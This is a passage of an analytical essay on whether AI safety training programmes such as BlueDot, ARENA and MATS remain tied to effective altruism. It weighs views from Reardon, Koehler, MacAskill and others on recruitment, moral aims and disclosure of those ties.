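Retreats have continued since the change of name from effective altruism to AI safety. Kaufman thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation in a hot tub at a retreat for the Harvard and MIT AI safety groups. Bergal would like more retreats where students meet professionals, and more large events for newcomers to AI risk "similar to EAG" (EA Global). These are effective altruist methods of recruitment, but churches, political parties and consulting firms do similar things with promising young people, so going on a retreat is little evidence of a person's philosophy.

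Attendance at effective altruist conferences is a better sign. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey of its users, 44% said EA Global had influenced their careers. That may be 44% of only those respondents whom CEA had influenced, since 64% credited the EA Forum, which CEA runs, and only 59% credited CEA at all. In 2023, eight senior people from Open Philanthropy, CEA and related organisations discussed whether to replace one of CEA's three annual conferences with one explicitly about AI or existential risk. They agreed that the change was worth trying and that EA Global should continue.

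People at LISA, London's main AI safety office, still go to Effective Altruism Global (EAG). In spring 2026 LISA's events calendar included a "Post-EAG integration session", where people back from the conference could reflect on it together. More than 50 had signed up and there was a waiting list. More than 120 had signed up for a conversation with William MacAskill. The same calendar advertised a talk on automating AI control research and two hackathons organised with BlueDot.

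Holding a gathering for people who had just been to an effective altruist conference shows that LISA has some interest in effective altruism. But the calendar does not show how many of LISA's regular users attended, and many of the attendees could have been outsiders. Inviting MacAskill is also weaker evidence of that interest than it would have been in 2015. He now works at Forethought on how society should handle advanced AI, which is reason enough for an AI safety office to invite him.

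### Giving and diet

Effective altruists were unusually likely to give away a fixed share of their income, and many avoided meat because of factory farming. Neither habit helps with technical AI work, so a specialist programme would probably lose them first. There is no good evidence on whether that has happened. Offices and bootcamps could report roughly how many of the meals they serve each day are vegetarian, but this would be a weak measure of participants' beliefs because people eat what they are served.

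The figures people quote come from Matt Reardon, whose complaint about "EA-adjacent" was the subject of an earlier argument. He described a retreat of about 25 people, held by a local EA group that had taken a neutral name. Three or four were vegetarian or vegan, where he would once have expected about 70%. People responded to a short talk on earning money to give away with polite nods and beginners' questions. He says he fictionalised the story, so it shows what worries him but can't be used to measure anything.

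Giving has also grown in scale among the people who made the most money from AI, but it is recognisably the same idea as a student pledging a tenth of a first salary. Anthropic's co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares in the company, and MacAskill expects hundreds of people with shares in AI companies to have very large sums to donate.

### Reardon's fear of losing the point

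Reardon's argument does not depend on the retreat. He thinks that people who care about doing good have adopted AI safety as a means to that end, and that they may gradually forget the end. In his account, an organisation plays down its moral aims to hire good engineers and meet officials. It works on smaller, respectable questions to build credibility, planning to use its influence later on the dangers it really cares about. By then it has new staff who never shared those aims, and the founders have spent years thinking about something else. He compares them to an idealistic politician who keeps making compromises to be more useful in the next parliament.

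He does not think this has happened yet. Most of the compromises seem sensible to him one at a time, and he accepts that many people working on AI have no reason to mention effective altruism. But it bothers him that the habits that might help them notice it happening, such as arguing about ethics or comparing their work with other causes, are disappearing at the same time. He suggests that anyone who believes their AI project does the most good should occasionally look hard at factory farming and explain why the project matters more, which may be difficult if the project aims to reduce regulation of software developers.

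A reader divided the danger into three mechanisms. An organisation might keep its aims but never decide that it has enough influence to start using it. Its aims might change as new people join and the most committed old ones leave. Or its staff might seek status, as everyone does, in a wider world that rewards product launches and fashionable policy issues more than reducing extinction risk. The reader guessed that the last was most common. Reardon thought that all three were happening and made each other worse.

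His most specific criticism was that BlueDot's most accessible reading on the risks of AI covered discrimination, copyright, the treatment of workers, privacy, loneliness and faulty self-driving cars before what he called "real risks". He had also met several people who had finished BlueDot's course and seemed unaware that anyone was worried about human extinction.

This was a fair complaint about that reading if the reading was meant to explain why BlueDot exists. It applies poorly to the newer AGI Strategy course, which concentrates on catastrophes. Reardon's phrase also assumes the conclusion he wants students to reach. For a civil servant who regulates hiring software, discrimination is a real risk that she needs to understand. The people he met are harder to dismiss, though he does not say how many there were. If an intelligent person can finish a course about catastrophic risk unaware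 of the catastrophe, something has gone wrong with the teaching, whatever one thinks of effective altruism.

### Why Koehler and MacAskill want to keep the ideas

Arden Koehler, who directs 80,000 Hours' website, argued in 2025 that work on AI itself needs effective altruism. She was explaining her team's approach, not the whole organisation's. Her team would keep teaching the movement's ideas and encouraging readers to get involved in it, even though 80,000 Hours had turned to AGI.

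Her first reason is that nobody knows what will make AI go well. Some important dangers, such as the use of AI to seize power, received little attention until recently, and researchers are still working out how to address them. People who have learned one agreed plan will be stuck when it turns out to be wrong. Effective altruism has to keep reconsidering its methods because it starts from a question as general as how to do the most good.

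She also thinks that the work needs people who reason explicitly about right and wrong. Advanced AI may force decisions on which ordinary morality offers little guidance, such as whether some AI systems deserve rights. The industry will offer money, power and prestige to people who make the wrong choices. A moral community can help its members resist these rewards by admiring them for other things.

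Koehler argued that people can behave well without talking about morality in familiar situations, where experience has shaped their instincts. A nurse does not need a theory of ethics to be kind to a patient, but nobody has any experience of sharing a country with machines that might be conscious. Koehler considered whether other communities could do the moral reasoning that such unfamiliar situations require. She found the AI safety field too keen on being professional to do much of it openly, and too focused on human interests to be comfortable with the question of AI rights. She would have liked a new movement designed for the purpose, but thought it would take too long to build and would probably fail.

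MacAskill made a related case that autumn in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025). He wanted the movement to take on the problems of a world with AGI that AI safety researchers mostly leave alone, such as the rights of AI systems, the character that companies give them, AI-assisted coups, and who should govern space. He suggested that at least 30% of what effective altruist courses teach should be about subjects like these. He rejected both the view that the movement has done its work and can fade away and the view that it should go back to global health and animals.

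He applied the argument to universities, where he thought the replacement of EA groups by AI safety groups had probably gone too far. A typical member is about 20 and needs around three years to start contributing to AI safety. A student recruited in 2025 would therefore begin in 2028, perhaps too late to affect how companies build the first very powerful systems, but still in time to work on what society does with them. The summit respondents' median estimate was an even chance of AGI by 2033, which would give her about five years, a short time but enough to do useful work. The argument therefore depends heavily on whose forecast is right.

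### Whether AI safety still needs the movement

The simplest reply is that AI safety can now recruit without any help. In 2022 Claire Zabel argued for putting AI ahead of effective altruism in recruitment. MacAskill accepts that this may have been good advice then, but he thinks the field has since overdone it. The best objection he had heard to his view is that interest in AI is booming, and a university with only an EA group will miss the boom. This convinced him that the right approach depends on the university. Where possible, he would have both an EA group and an AI safety group, with some shared events.

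Respondents to the 2024 talent survey already strongly agreed that top universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups, and that AI safety needs many people who are not effective altruists. Separate groups require twice as many organisers, though, and the able student who might run one is often the same person who might run the other.

Some people who saw Koehler's memo before she published it doubted that teaching the ideas achieves much. One thought the concepts only influence people already inclined that way, and that the real benefit lies in attracting such people and introducing them to one another. If so, adding a week of moral philosophy to ARENA would have little effect on a physicist who came to learn reinforcement learning. Koehler thought her readers learned something new from the material. Nobody seems to have tested this, for example by giving half of a course's students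 the extra reading and comparing what the two halves did a year later.

Supporters also cite the movement's results. One commenter listed well-known AI safety researchers and grantmakers who had posted on the EA Forum, and claimed that nearly everyone doing the best work shares the movement's values. Another pointed out that the people with most influence over AI are those building it, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, who is unsympathetic to effective altruism. The first commenter replied that he had meant the areas he considered most valuable. That makes the claim close to circular, because effective altruists will tend to value the kinds of work that other effective altruists do.

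One reader was harsher, calling effective altruist AI safety "a talent program for Anthropic". She had loved the movement for its willingness to do unglamorous work, and thought it now taught young people to want important jobs at AI companies. Others have blamed 80,000 Hours for sending people into companies where they ended up making AI more powerful. Even one leader at CEA's summit thought that most AI safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs", but was fine with that as long as the field did other things too.

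The incentives point that way. MacAskill estimated that a technical safety researcher could start at an AI company on around $1 million a year, including shares. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation has paid for much of the British training, was also an early investor in Anthropic. One commenter worried that effective altruists might go easy on a company in which their friends and donors hold so much wealth.

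Someone who had worked on several AI safety projects replied that the scrappiest and least glamorous had been more than 80% effective altruists, while the teams at AI companies that deal with everyday misuse usually seemed to be less than a quarter. These are one person's estimates, but they suggest that critics may be wrong to blame the movement. A machine learning engineer who has never heard of effective altruism can also accept $1 million a year, and has one less reason to refuse it. Finding out whether the movement sends people to the companies or holds some of them back would require comparing where its members and other trainees go after the same course. BlueDot and ARENA name some of their graduates' employers, but the comparison would also require knowing which graduates were effective altruists.

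### The charge of hiding it

Reardon fears that AI safety organisations will forget their effective altruist aims. Critics outside the movement often suspect that the organisations still hold these aims but no longer disclose them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports such a suspicion about AI Impacts, a group that surveyed AI researchers about the risk of extinction. Some researchers suggested that money from EA Funds had influenced how the group framed its questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that more people were reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda".

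That dispute was about a survey, and anyone making the same charge against the British training programmes would have to rely mostly on their history and funding, and on omissions such as BlueDot's silence about EA Cambridge. The effective altruist *Opportunities Board* has listed a BlueDot course on the future of AI, with "Direct/increased engagement with EA" as one of the course's benefits. A student who found the course through a search engine might not expect this. But the label only shows how the board's editors saw the course, and BlueDot may not have chosen it.

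The best-documented case of someone playing down the connection to effective altruism comes from Anthropic, which employs graduates of these programmes. In 2025 its president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* that she was no expert on effective altruism and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy, and her brother Dario, who runs Anthropic, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Effective altruists were among those most annoyed by her remarks. Several said they did not mind Anthropic declining the label, but that denying something so easy to check made them trust the company less.

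An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist replied that many colleagues did too, and that the quotations were misleading on their own. The employee would not have said the same things, but said it is hard to look good when a journalist is searching your past statements for the most damaging one. Another commenter, who had tried to hire people for leading roles in the movement, said some had refused because they did not want strangers discussing their private lives on its forum. People may therefore keep quiet about effective altruism to avoid bad press or protect their privacy, rather than as part of a plan.

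Before 80,000 Hours turned to AGI, critics made a milder version of the charge, that it should be more open about its longtermism. Five of the eight senior people who discussed the movement's outreach in 2023 agreed. A staff member replied that the organisation did explain its priorities and seldom met readers who misunderstood them, but accepted that the front page and introductory essay could make these clearer. Since the turn to AGI, it has been hard to accuse 80,000 Hours of hiding what it wants people to work on.

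The British programmes are mostly open about that too. BlueDot's description of AGI Strategy makes clear that it is not an ordinary course in using chatbots. One reviewer of MATS wanted it to be even franker, and suggested that its website should say AI could kill literally everyone. The reviewer suspected that some applicants had merely heard that MATS looks good on a CV. A programme full of people like that has the problem Reardon described, and any effective altruist core it has is not indoctrinating them much.

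A newcomer may not learn where the organisers' ideas came from or who pays for the course. This matters less than the purpose of the training, but it matters to someone deciding how far to trust a reading list. BlueDot could easily add a sentence about EA Cambridge and its main funder to its published history. One OAISI committee member already mentions effective altruism in an online profile, without any obvious harm.

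MacAskill thinks that after FTX, effective altruism's leaders began to ask what was good for the brand when they should have been asking what was true. Since the movement will be controversial anyway, he argues, its members may as well be candid. He asked experienced people who now work on AI to talk about the movement in public a little, and thought that even two podcasts or blog posts a year from each would make a real difference.

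The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed about the damage but disagreed about the remedy. In *Variously Effective Altruism* (2025), he wrote that the brand was toxic enough for people to use it as a political accusation, and that the movement's calculating approach to publicity had begun long before FTX. He wondered why MacAskill wanted to attach such a name to new and politically delicate subjects, and said he would keep anything labelled effective altruist away from them. A reader replied with Rethink Priorities' finding that few Americans know the term and most of those who do like it. Both could be right, because a name that does no harm among the general public can still cause trouble in a congressional office.

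By February 2026 MacAskill thought the movement was growing strongly again. In an interview with Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, he said effective giving had grown 40–50% over the past year, to about $1.8 billion, and the community had grown about 20%. If he is right, AI safety organisers have less to fear from being associated with effective altruism than they did in 2023. But donations to malaria charities can rise without more effective altruists applying to ARENA, and a larger movement might not have more influence on AI safety courses. MacAskill had written a few months earlier that improving the movement's culture now mattered more than making it bigger.
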